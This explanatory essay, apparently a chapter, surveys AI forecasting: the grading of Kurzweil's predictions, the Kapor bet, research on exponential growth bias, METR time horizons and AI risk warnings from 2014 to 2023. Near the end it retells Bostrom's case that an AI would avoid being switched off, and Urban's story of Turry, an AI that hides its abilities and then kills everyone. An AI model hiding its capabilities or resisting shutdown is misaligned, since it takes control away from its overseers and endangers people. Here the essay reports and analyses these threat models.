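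Kurzweil says in his defence that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that he started collecting data to learn what components would be available by the time he finished a product. His motives have no bearing on the price of computing, so questioning them is a poor argument against the forecast. But doubts about his motives may have affected how people heard him. People who take a forecast for a creed will probably stop at asking whether they believe it, without considering what to do about it.

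### Why the scores differ

In October 2010 Kurzweil graded the 147 forecasts for 2009 that he counted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, which puts 86% in the first two groups. Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that others, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, often repeat this claim.

Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the study of ninety-five AI predictions, wanted a more independent check. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people responded, and a second group came through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. In 2020, Armstrong had 34 assessors grade 105 statements from the forecasts for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate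 Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

| Forecasts for | Judged by | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's most prominent defence is that critics count forecasts as wrong when they are merely late. In the 1999 book he predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion operations per second by 2009. One critic called this "laughably wrong", because the fastest machine in 2010 was still about eight times too slow. Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building one that would start work in 2012. If computers double in speed every year, a factor of eight is only three years, so both men were describing the same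 delay. But lateness explains only a small part of the gap between the scores, because Kurzweil's score is still 78% without the 12 "essentially correct" forecasts, which are the ones he expected to come true within a year or two.

Most of the gap comes from how people read vague statements. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked by a "body LAN", a small personal network. He marked this essentially correct. He imagined someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player and a wireless headset in her pockets and a notebook computer and a printer in front of her, each containing one or more computers. He also counted each processing core as a computer, noting that new chips had two, four or eight.

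A stricter judge would object to almost every part of Kurzweil's count. Most people in 2009 did not carry four gadgets, a printer on a desk is not really "around" anyone's body, and one of Armstrong's readers pointed out that a chip with several cores is still one computer. The counting method alone can decide the verdict. A phone with eight cores, a watch with two and a pair of earbuds with one each make a dozen computers by Kurzweil's method and four by the ordinary one. Still, he foresaw in the 1990s that people would wear several small computers that communicate with each other, which was a good insight. Neither "true" nor "false" describes such a forecast well, and Kurzweil resolved the doubt in favor of "true" and the volunteers in favor of "false".

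Vague forecasts also cause trouble because audiences hear a bold claim and Kurzweil later defends a modest one. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* quotes him telling the TED conference in 2005 that "by 2010 computers will disappear". He meant that tiny processors would be embedded in other things, which was already happening and was a much less exciting prediction.

These percentages can't settle whether Kurzweil is a good forecaster. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance and called him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment", but nobody knows what score chance would produce on statements like these. Some forecasts were easy, such as the one for 2019 that assessors rated highest, which said that the human underclass would still be an issue. Others depend on the same trend, so a person who expects chips to improve can get several right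 for that one reason. Kurzweil also gave no probabilities, which would have let judges give him more credit for the hard forecasts.

The kinds of mistakes Kurzweil made are more informative than the totals. Every assessor agreed that five of his forecasts for 2019 were false, and all five concerned virtual reality. A reader of Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and does much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps, for example, became good enough just before the 2019 deadline. This slightly favours his forecast of human-level AI for 2029, since the difficult part is the software. But his longer forecasts did worse than his shorter ones, and 2029 was thirty years away when he chose it. If he is usually a decade too early, human-level AI will arrive around 2039, or in 2059 if things usually take twice as long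 as he expects.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Their combined stake of $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Kapor co-founded, if he wins, and to Kurzweil's own foundation if he loses. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and living a human life, which a machine could know about only second-hand.

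Turing had left most details of his test open, so the two men negotiated their own rules. According to *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029.

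These terms keep Kurzweil from claiming an easy win, and he has not tried to. In 2014 the organisers of a much easier test announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript to show why, and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and an AI system simultaneously, then say which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. But the conversations lasted five minutes, and Kurzweil's bet that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2029 requires two hours. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objects that fooling many people briefly does not show that a system could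 fool a trained judge for hours. He also considers the test a measure of human gullibility. The first objection is a good one, and the bet's rules largely address it. In September 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

Kurzweil has prepared a defence in case he loses his bet with Kapor. In a film he co-wrote, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then deserve the money, but asks whose vision of the future would have been correct, since his critics expect such a machine in centuries or never. This is a reasonable answer to people who think human-level AI is impossible, but it is less helpful to someone who has planned around the date.

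### Good news that asked for nothing

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil explains people's calm about the future by saying that most of them hold an "intuitive linear view", in which the next decade brings about as much change as the last one. The public didn't notice when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 computers in two years during the 1980s, but everyone noticed when it grew from 20 million to 80 million just as quickly a decade later. Psychologists have since confirmed in experiments that people underestimate exponential growth.

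Even readers who fully accepted Kurzweil's argument had no reason to act on it, because stronger evidence for his law made people's choices seem to matter less. He opens "The Law of Accelerating Returns" by promising readers $40 trillion just for reading and understanding the essay. In his 2010 review, he stresses that the price of computing has fallen smoothly through two world wars and the Great Depression. A voter who believes that even a world war cannot disturb the trend would not expect to change it by writing to her representative.

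In the same essay, Kurzweil says that progress "will literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion that they can pull the plug. These claims are alarming, but he goes on to assure his readers that superhuman intelligences will look to ordinary people like "transcendent servants", and that civilisation will remain human because its machines grew out of human designs. He offers very little argument that machines beyond human control would still want to serve.

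Kurzweil's clearest request to the public was to look after their health. He and the physician Terry Grossman wrote *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. People who took this advice were at least acting on a timeline, but they were preparing to enjoy the future rather than trying to change it.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read part of Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out and was horrified. In April 2000 Wired published his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy accepted that computers would keep improving, and he expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030. He thought robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines might all be able to copy themselves, so that one accident or malicious person could do unlimited damage. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need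 rare materials and a large organisation, these technologies might need only knowledge. He asked scientists and governments to give up the most dangerous lines of research, a policy he called "relinquishment".

Kurzweil and Joy both expected new technologies to change the world beyond recognition within a few decades. Kurzweil recalls that event organisers often paired them as the optimist and the pessimist, and that he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies were centuries away. He rejected only Joy's proposal to relinquish them. Audiences who came to see an optimist debate a pessimist may easily have missed how much the two men agreed.

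In his essay, Joy warned of a danger and proposed a response, but no government gave up the research he named. Kurzweil's cheerfulness can therefore explain only part of the public's calm. Joy asked for an enormous sacrifice to prevent a harm thirty years away, and most people could not have made that sacrifice even if they had agreed with him. The comparison also has no control group, and nobody measured what Kurzweil's or Joy's readers did afterwards.

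### Three years from 2029

*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (ma.hu, 2026) reports that Kurzweil still expects human-level AI around 2029, a date many experts found far too optimistic when he first gave it. The date no longer stands out, because it now falls between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the expert panel's median of 2050.

Kurzweil's consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster who learns from evidence would normally change his estimate at least a little in 27 years, especially after a different route replaced the one he favoured. But he deserves credit for picking a year that serious forecasters now argue about at a time when few of them would have considered it.

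Kurzweil's newest prediction, made in the summer of 2026, is that people will reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2032, the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* quotes his reasoning that computers will generate millions of possible treatments for every problem and test them on simulated humans by 2030. Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* reports sceptics' reply that most of the large gains in life expectancy during the twentieth century came from preventing early deaths with vaccines, antibiotics and sanitation, and that adding years at the end of life is much harder. Kurzweil will be 84 in 2032, and this forecast might be wishful thinking about his own death, though his AI forecast does not look like it.

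Newspapers have helped to obscure Kurzweil's 2029 forecast, the only one of his dates that falls within the next few years and the one that other forecasters now take seriously. None of five headlines about his forecasts mentioned it. The headline of Orf (2026), *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Popular Mechanics article that a Croatian newspaper reprinted in November, said the singularity would arrive within 19 years. A Romanian and a Hungarian headline also gave 2045, and two headlines about ageing gave 2032. Orf also writes that Kurzweil tied human-level AI to computers capable of a trillion operations per second, one twenty-thousandth of the figure in Kurzweil's own calculation.

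## Why people underestimate exponential growth

Kurzweil's "intuitive linear view" is close to what psychologists call *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate where exponential growth leads. Psychologists have measured this bias since the 1970s, and people who warn about AI now use it to explain why the public stays calm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have no intuitive feel for such growth, so they find scenarios of very fast AI progress unrealistic and easily dismiss them. The paper takes this argument from older experiments and does not test it on AI. The bias is real, and enormous in some experiments, but it probably explains less about attitudes to AI than the paper suggests.

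### Reading a curve that doubles

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor in each equal period. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T months, its size after t months is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Suppose the best AI system's time horizon rises from 30 minutes to 60 in four months. A reader who assumes linear growth expects it to gain another 30 minutes every four months and reach 4 hours, half a working day, after two more years. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will instead reach 64 hours, more than a week and a half of work. With continued doubling, AI can do a 40-hour task, a full working week, after about 21 months, while the linear forecast puts this 26 years away.

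*Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to the growth of epidemics, points out that exponential growth need not be fast. It causes trouble because the doubling time stays the same while the amounts get bigger. If someone puts one drop of water in an empty Olympic swimming pool and doubles the number of drops every ten seconds, the pool is only about 1.5% full after five minutes but overflows a minute later.

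METR's time-horizon measurements are the best-known evidence that some AI abilities grow exponentially. METR measures the length of each task, mostly in software, by timing skilled people on it. The table gives the task length at which each AI system succeeds half the time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
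| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

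In February 2025, someone who drew a straight line through only the first two rows would have expected a time horizon of about an hour and a half by February 2026. Assuming steady doubling instead would have given about four and a half hours. Both estimates would have been too low because the doubling had sped up.

METR's estimate of the doubling time therefore depends on where the series starts. In the January figures, it was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, a one-hour time horizon would grow to 13, 48 or 295 hours in two years. The highest figure is 22 times the lowest, so two people who understand exponential growth can disagree by more than the sixteen-fold error of a reader who extrapolates in a straight line.

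METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 64 hours in the example is four times that limit. Testing whether the doubling has continued that far requires new, much longer tasks, and METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

### Pollution, furniture and a virus

Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the founding experiment in 1975. They showed people tables and graphs of a growing quantity, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to extrapolate it by intuition. The quantity followed y = e^(bx). If b is 1, the index runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years and reaches about 22,000 five years later. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct value, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

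Critics have since found flaws in the experiment's design. One that matters especially for AI is that the "correct" answer assumes the pattern continues. A participant who expected a government to step in before pollution grew 150-fold would have counted as biased, even though her expectation was sensible.

Later researchers avoided this difficulty by asking about loans, for which the correct answer can be calculated. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used a US survey that asked households how much they would repay in total for $1,000 of furniture bought in twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. Someone who answered $1,200 might say 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Most people's answers were too low. Households that made larger errors also borrowed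 more and saved less, even after the analysis controlled for many other differences between households. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the bias affects decisions outside the laboratory.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, millions of people had to judge exponential growth at the same time, and people who warn about AI often compare the present with February 2020. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

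Some of that error may have come from not following the news closely. Conservatives also underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump's statements playing down the virus. How people judge a trend therefore seems to depend on whom they listen to as well as on how well they extrapolate.

### Presentations that reduce the error

In their second study, Lammers and colleagues gave half the participants a three-sentence warning that many people thought coronavirus cases were rising at a steady pace, when they were doubling every three days. These participants' guesses followed the true curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more than the others did (p = 0.019).

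In the third study, every participant learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. Half then guessed the number 15 days ahead directly, while the rest first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and its members supported social distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024). Both groups knew the doubling time, so knowing it was not enough without applying it several times.

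Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, compared several ways of presenting the same growth. On 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops, 459 Swiss university students outside science and engineering answered questions about a country with 974 cases. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. Some estimated how many people would be infected after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million cases. Schonger and Sele asked them not to use calculators.

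| What students read | What they estimated | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1,000,000 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Grows 26% a day | Days until 1,000,000 cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1,000,000 cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

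The students made similar mistakes about the benefit of slowing the disease. Measures that cut growth to 9% a day would have avoided about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median estimate was 8,600 among students given growth rates and 82,000 among those given doubling times. Students were also asked how much time the country would gain before reaching a million cases. The median answer was 60 days with growth rates and 50 days, which was correct, with doubling times.

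The median can be correct even if most students were wrong, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. But the improvement is large, because doublings make the arithmetic easier. Going from 974 cases to a million takes about ten doublings, and at three days each that is 30 days. Most people can work that out in their heads, but few can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power. Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth helped much less, and students who knew this still underestimated it drastically.

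*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made much smaller errors when they extrapolated an inverted, falling series instead of a rising one, though only about a quarter of those shown numbers met the statistical standard. A writer could apply this to Kurzweil's chart of computing by showing what a calculation costs instead of how many calculations $1,000 buys. Adding more points to a rising curve is less promising, since Wagenaar and Timmers found in 1978 that extra data did not improve people's extrapolations.

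For AI, these results suggest that "the time horizon doubles every four months" is a better phrasing than "the time horizon grows by 19% a month", though the two mean the same. Communicators can improve it further by adding that the horizon would grow from one-hour tasks to week-long tasks in about 21 months if the doubling continued. They need to keep the "if", because people more easily mistake a forecast for a fact when it is easy to understand.

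Corrections may not work as well for AI as they did for COVID-19. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also found that teaching people about the bias reduced it and increased their consent to social distancing. But Lammers and colleagues note that earlier attempts to correct the bias mostly failed, and they think theirs succeeded because the virus threatened people personally and filled the news. Few people who read about AI's time horizon feel that kind of personal threat or see that much news coverage. People who most consistently assume linear growth also tend to be especially confident in their forecasts, so they have little reason to look for a correction.

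### Meikle and Bonner's test on AI

In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner applied the idea of exponential growth bias to AI in two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, they concluded that people underestimate AI's capabilities because of this bias, and that people reject the unwelcome implications of fast progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. The second tendency is a form of *motivated reasoning*, in which people's wishes influence what they conclude. For one question, participants had to imagine that AI equals human intelligence in twenty years and say how positive they felt about that future.

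Meikle illustrates the bias by asking whether someone would rather have a billion dollars or a cent doubled 64 times. The university's article on underestimating exponential growth puts the doubled cent at more than 184 billion dollars, and nobody noticed that this is a million times too small. The doubled cent is actually worth about 184 quadrillion dollars, and it passes a billion dollars at the 37th doubling.

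*Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle 2018), a dissertation that led up to the paper, tested both ideas in six studies. In one, 455 people estimated how much a dollar would be worth after 20 and 40 years at one of six growth rates. At 10% a year, 61% of participants guessed too low for 20 years, and at 50% nearly everyone did. At 100%, a dollar becomes about $1.05 million in 20 years, and the median error was $1.03 million. The fastest rate in the study was 500% a year. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by 700% a year, so people's intuition is probably even less accurate for METR's trend.

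The evidence for exponential growth bias is weaker for AI than for bank deposits. In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 Americans when computers would manage various tasks. Meikle counted four of the tasks as already done, such as beating professional poker players, which an AI called Libratus had achieved earlier that year. The median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5% and 15% of participants said "never". This shows that people were behind on AI news, but it isn't evidence of exponential growth bias, because nobody in the study had a curve to extrapolate. Someone who hadn't heard about Libratus would have given the same answer if AI had improved linearly.

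In another study, Meikle asked 388 members of the public questions from two earlier surveys of AI experts. He expected exponential growth bias to make people think AI was further away than the experts did, but the public's dates were earlier. The public's median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, while the experts had said about 2045. For a 90% chance, the public said 2055 and the experts 2075. The public also expected a computer to pass an hour-long Turing test by 2030, ten years earlier than the experts predicted.

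### Rejecting one's own numbers

In one of Meikle's studies, 802 people chose how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers improved each year. Meikle calculated what their answers implied for 50 years later and asked how much they agreed with the result. A participant who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent, and that computers improved by 50% a year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

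People agreed slightly less when the computers were overtaking humans than when they were overtaking chimpanzees, with averages of 4.29 and 4.54 on a seven-point scale. Among those who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle took the difference as evidence that people resist conclusions they dislike.

"Reject" overstates these results, since even participants who read about humans agreed slightly more than they disagreed. Their doubts may also have been reasonable. Participants picked their growth rate from a list of five, probably without much thought. Someone who chooses 50%, and then learns that this leads to machines 600,000 times more intelligent than herself, may decide that 50% was too high, or that no such rate could last for half a century. People often test an assumption by checking whether it has absurd consequences. This doesn't explain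 the difference between the human and chimpanzee results, but that difference is modest, and a claim about surpassing chimpanzees is easier to believe.

Another study gives better evidence of motivated disbelief. Meikle asked 639 people whether they agreed with statements about the future, such as that by 2060 computers and robots would be able to do most of the tasks that humans can do today. Some statements made only the prediction, some added a pleasant result, such as the freedom to pursue one's passions, and others added an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain version, 4.15 for the pleasant one and 3.66 for the unpleasant one. Every added claim makes a statement less likely to be true, so agreement should have fallen in both cases, but it fell only when the added result was unpleasant. This drop may not be motivated disbelief, though, because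 a person can believe that machines will be able to do most tasks and doubt that mass unemployment will follow, as many economists do.

Meikle also expected the two biases to strengthen each other, so that people would be least willing to accept fast growth when it led to something bad. In his study of 909 people, participants were less willing to accept bad consequences than good ones, and less willing to accept consequences of fast growth than of slow growth, but he found no sign that either effect strengthened the other. One group read that the number of jobs affected by computers and robots would rise by 50% a year from 50,000, and then judged whether computers would help with or replace humans in essentially all jobs by 2055. At that rate the total would pass all 125 million US jobs by 2038, 17 years before the date in the question. Yet this group agreed less than the group that read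 about steady growth and was asked about the year 4516. Exponential growth bias would predict this, though the second group also had a much later date to consider.

### How much of the calm the bias explains

People who distrust exponential forecasts are sometimes right. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out that most exponential processes have limits, the same objection Modis made to Kurzweil's curve. Suppose the time horizon in the earlier example doubles for only one more year, then stops at 8 hours. The straight-line reader, who expected 4 hours, is off by a factor of two, and the reader who expected 64 hours by a factor of eight. Developers could run short of money, electricity or good training data, and nobody knows when. METR's series has sped up so far, which is evidence against an early limit but doesn't rule one out.

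A curve of benchmark results does not show how much AI will affect people's lives. Twice as many cases of a disease means twice as many sick people, but a system that can do two-hour tasks does not matter twice as much as one that can do one-hour tasks. METR's headline time horizons are also the task lengths at which systems succeed only half the time. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% success but only 3.1 hours at 80%, and an employer who needs reliable work cares more about the lower number. Effects on society could lag far behind the curve, or they could arrive suddenly once systems become reliable enough to work alone. Someone who expects a lag can understand exponential growth and still feel calm.

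Experts can understand exponential growth and still disagree about AI timelines. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both know what doubling means, but their dates differ by decades. They disagree about whether the growth will continue, whether AI's own research will speed it up, and how well a long time horizon predicts performance on the rest of a job. Experts may share some of the bias, since Lammers and colleagues report that it appears even in people with more mathematical training. This bias might partly explain why researchers' combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. But the researchers had also just seen ChatGPT, which surprised even people who extrapolated well.

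The way the public usually hears about AI timelines also limits how much the bias can explain. A forecast such as "human-level AI by 2047" gives readers the date when AI passes a threshold, so they don't have to extrapolate. The students in Schonger and Sele's study made the fewest mistakes when they thought in dates and doublings. Most people have never seen METR's curve, and they can hardly underestimate a trend they haven't heard of. The bias also can't explain why a person who says AI might destroy humanity still ranks it below housing prices as a concern.

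Exponential growth bias therefore probably explains only a small part of why the public is calm about whether powerful AI is coming. It may explain more of the belief that there will be time to react once the effects are obvious. People who watched the swimming pool for five minutes would see it 1.5% full and might reasonably decide to check again in another five. A voter who plans to worry about AI once it affects her own job could be making the same mistake, if the effects grow as quickly as the time horizon does.

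Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by adapting Lammers and colleagues' third study. They could give all participants the current time horizon and its doubling time, have half of them work out its growth over the next two years in steps, and then ask everyone how soon governments should act. None of the experiments described here did this. If the stepwise group wanted earlier action, that would be stronger evidence that the bias makes urgency hard to convey. The COVID-19 results suggest that they would, but those participants already knew what to do, which was to stay at home.

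## From promise to warning, 2014 to 2023

Kurzweil told his readers that machines would probably overtake people within their lifetimes, and he presented this as good news. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, thought it could happen within the century and warned that it might be the greatest danger humanity would ever face. Nine years after his book came out, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

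### Bostrom and his famous readers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom started from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and asked what the resulting machine would try to do. He argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine could be brilliant at pursuing something pointless. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody around to switch the machine off, so a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal might kill everyone without any ill will.

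Bostrom did not commit to a date. According to the blog Wait But Why (2015), he thought superintelligence could arrive in ten years or at the end of the century, and would probably take people by surprise. He also did not know how long it would take to learn to control such a machine. Starting early is sensible given both uncertainties, but that message is much less exciting than a deadline.

Most people heard Bostrom's conclusion from someone more famous. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he said that developers were "summoning the demon", and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Neither man gave a date in these remarks. Musk's demon metaphor also implied that AI would be malicious, which Bostrom's argument does not require,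 so anyone who found the idea of an evil computer silly could dismiss the warning without hearing the argument.

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives on Mars yet, and settlers would see overcrowding coming decades ahead. If AI gives the same notice, Ng was right to wait. But his comparison only works if progress is slow, and Bostrom expected the last step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to be fast.

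### Tim Urban explains the curve

*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) combined Kurzweil's view that progress is accelerating with Bostrom's warnings about the dangers of AI, for readers who had never thought about either. Urban published the first part on his blog, Wait But Why, on 22 January 2015. According to Knowledge at Wharton, its fans included Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. A forum post with the same title as the essay reported that the first part had 22,000 shares by the day the second came out, and predicted that the essay would be the standard popular introduction to AI risk for years.

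Urban opens with a graph of human progress over time, on which a stick figure stands just before the line turns almost vertical, and asks how it would feel to stand there. He then redraws the graph without anything to the figure's right, because nobody can see the future, and the remaining line is nearly flat. He uses the two drawings to explain how life could feel normal just before very rapid change.

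A steady exponential has no bend. The place where it appears to turn sharply upward depends on the length of the axis, so a person in 1950 could have drawn herself at the bottom of the same steep rise. The drawings are therefore not evidence that anyone is standing at that point.

In the first part, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted, Urban uses time travel to illustrate how progress has sped up. A man brought from 1750 to 2015 might die of shock. To do the same to somebody else, he would have to fetch a person from about 12,000 BC, before farming and cities, because a visitor from 1500 would merely be impressed by 1750. The person from 12,000 BC would in turn need to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language. Urban calls the amount of change that would kill a visitor a "Die Progress Unit". Hunter-gatherers took over 100,000 years to produce that much change, farming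 societies about 12,000 years, and industrial societies only a couple of centuries.

This is a clever way around the lack of a unit of progress in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Urban keeps the amount of change fixed and shortens the time it takes, so his readers don't have to calculate anything. The same switch helped Schonger and Sele's students.

However, the unit can't support a forecast. Urban suggests the next fatal shock might come by 2030, but the date depends on how much the interval between shocks shrinks. The last interval was about 45 times shorter than the one before it, and a similar reduction would put the next shock in 2021. The earlier interval shrank only about eightfold, which would put the next shock in 2047. Urban also chose the visitors' dates himself, and nobody has measured how shocked they would be.

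He borrows most of his numbers from Kurzweil. One is that $1,000 bought about a trillionth of a brain's computing power in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015, so it should buy a whole brain's worth by 2025. He adds to Kurzweil's point about straight-line thinking that recent history can mislead even careful readers, because they may be looking at the slow part of an S-curve. He thought 2008 to 2015 was one of these slow periods.

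The second part turns to Bostrom. Urban pictures every species walking along a balance beam, with extinction on one side and immortality on the other, and expects superintelligence to knock humanity off. To show how humanity could fall toward extinction, he tells a story about Turry, a machine that a small company builds to handwrite notes that read "We love our customers." Turry is programmed to write as many notes as possible and keep improving. The engineers connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth suddenly dies, and Turry covers the planet with stacks of notes.

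Urban's story corrects the impression of an evil AI that Musk's demon gives, since its machine, Turry, never turns evil or changes its goal. But Turry hides its abilities until it strikes, so the engineers' last month is perfectly calm. A reader who accepts this learns that calm is no evidence of safety and that nothing she could observe would tell her whether to worry, which makes it hard to say when she should act.

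Urban is least careful with dates. He takes 2040 as the median date for human-level AI from Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose experts also gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Urban guesses that they would have given a 50% chance for twenty years, and adds this to 2040 to get 2060. He calls the twenty years a ballpark estimate, but later in the same essay he writes that "the median expert put that moment at 2060", although no expert had been asked for that date. In the most vivid scene of the first part, an AI with the understanding of a four-year-old becomes superintelligent in two and a half hours, although the experts thought even two years unlikely.

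He ends by admitting that he wants humanity to be extremely cautious and also wants superintelligence to arrive before he dies. His only request to readers is "So let's talk about it." Writing on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, Guan (2015) recommended the essay as a "perfect primer for the layperson."

### Four warnings in one spring

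OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people could try the technology. In January 2023, people inside AI labs called Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, as Harris recalls in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026). The two had founded the Center for Humane Technology and were known for criticising social media. In March, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, they gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". Three more prominent warnings followed by the end of May.

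| Warning | Main claim | Date for human-level AI or beyond | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI Dilemma", March | Companies are racing to release systems that nobody understands | None | Slow public release, but continue research |
| Pause letter, March | Labs are racing to build minds that nobody can reliably control | None | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
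| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May | AI may overtake people sooner than he had thought, and might escape control | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | Don't scale up further until researchers know whether they can control it |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May | AI could cause human extinction | None | Make reducing the risk a global priority |

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months. Its signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one, but the labs did not agree and no government imposed one. Six months was the only period in the request, and a reader could easily have mistaken it for the time left before AI caused harm, because people rarely ask for an immediate halt to something whose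 harms are decades away.

Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, said he left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He had previously thought that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 or more years away. His new range was the only timeline in the four warnings, and he expressed doubts about it when he gave it.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, kept its statement to one sentence, in which it called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the sentence was so short, people who disagreed about dates and remedies could all sign it, but it gave readers no action to take and no deadline.

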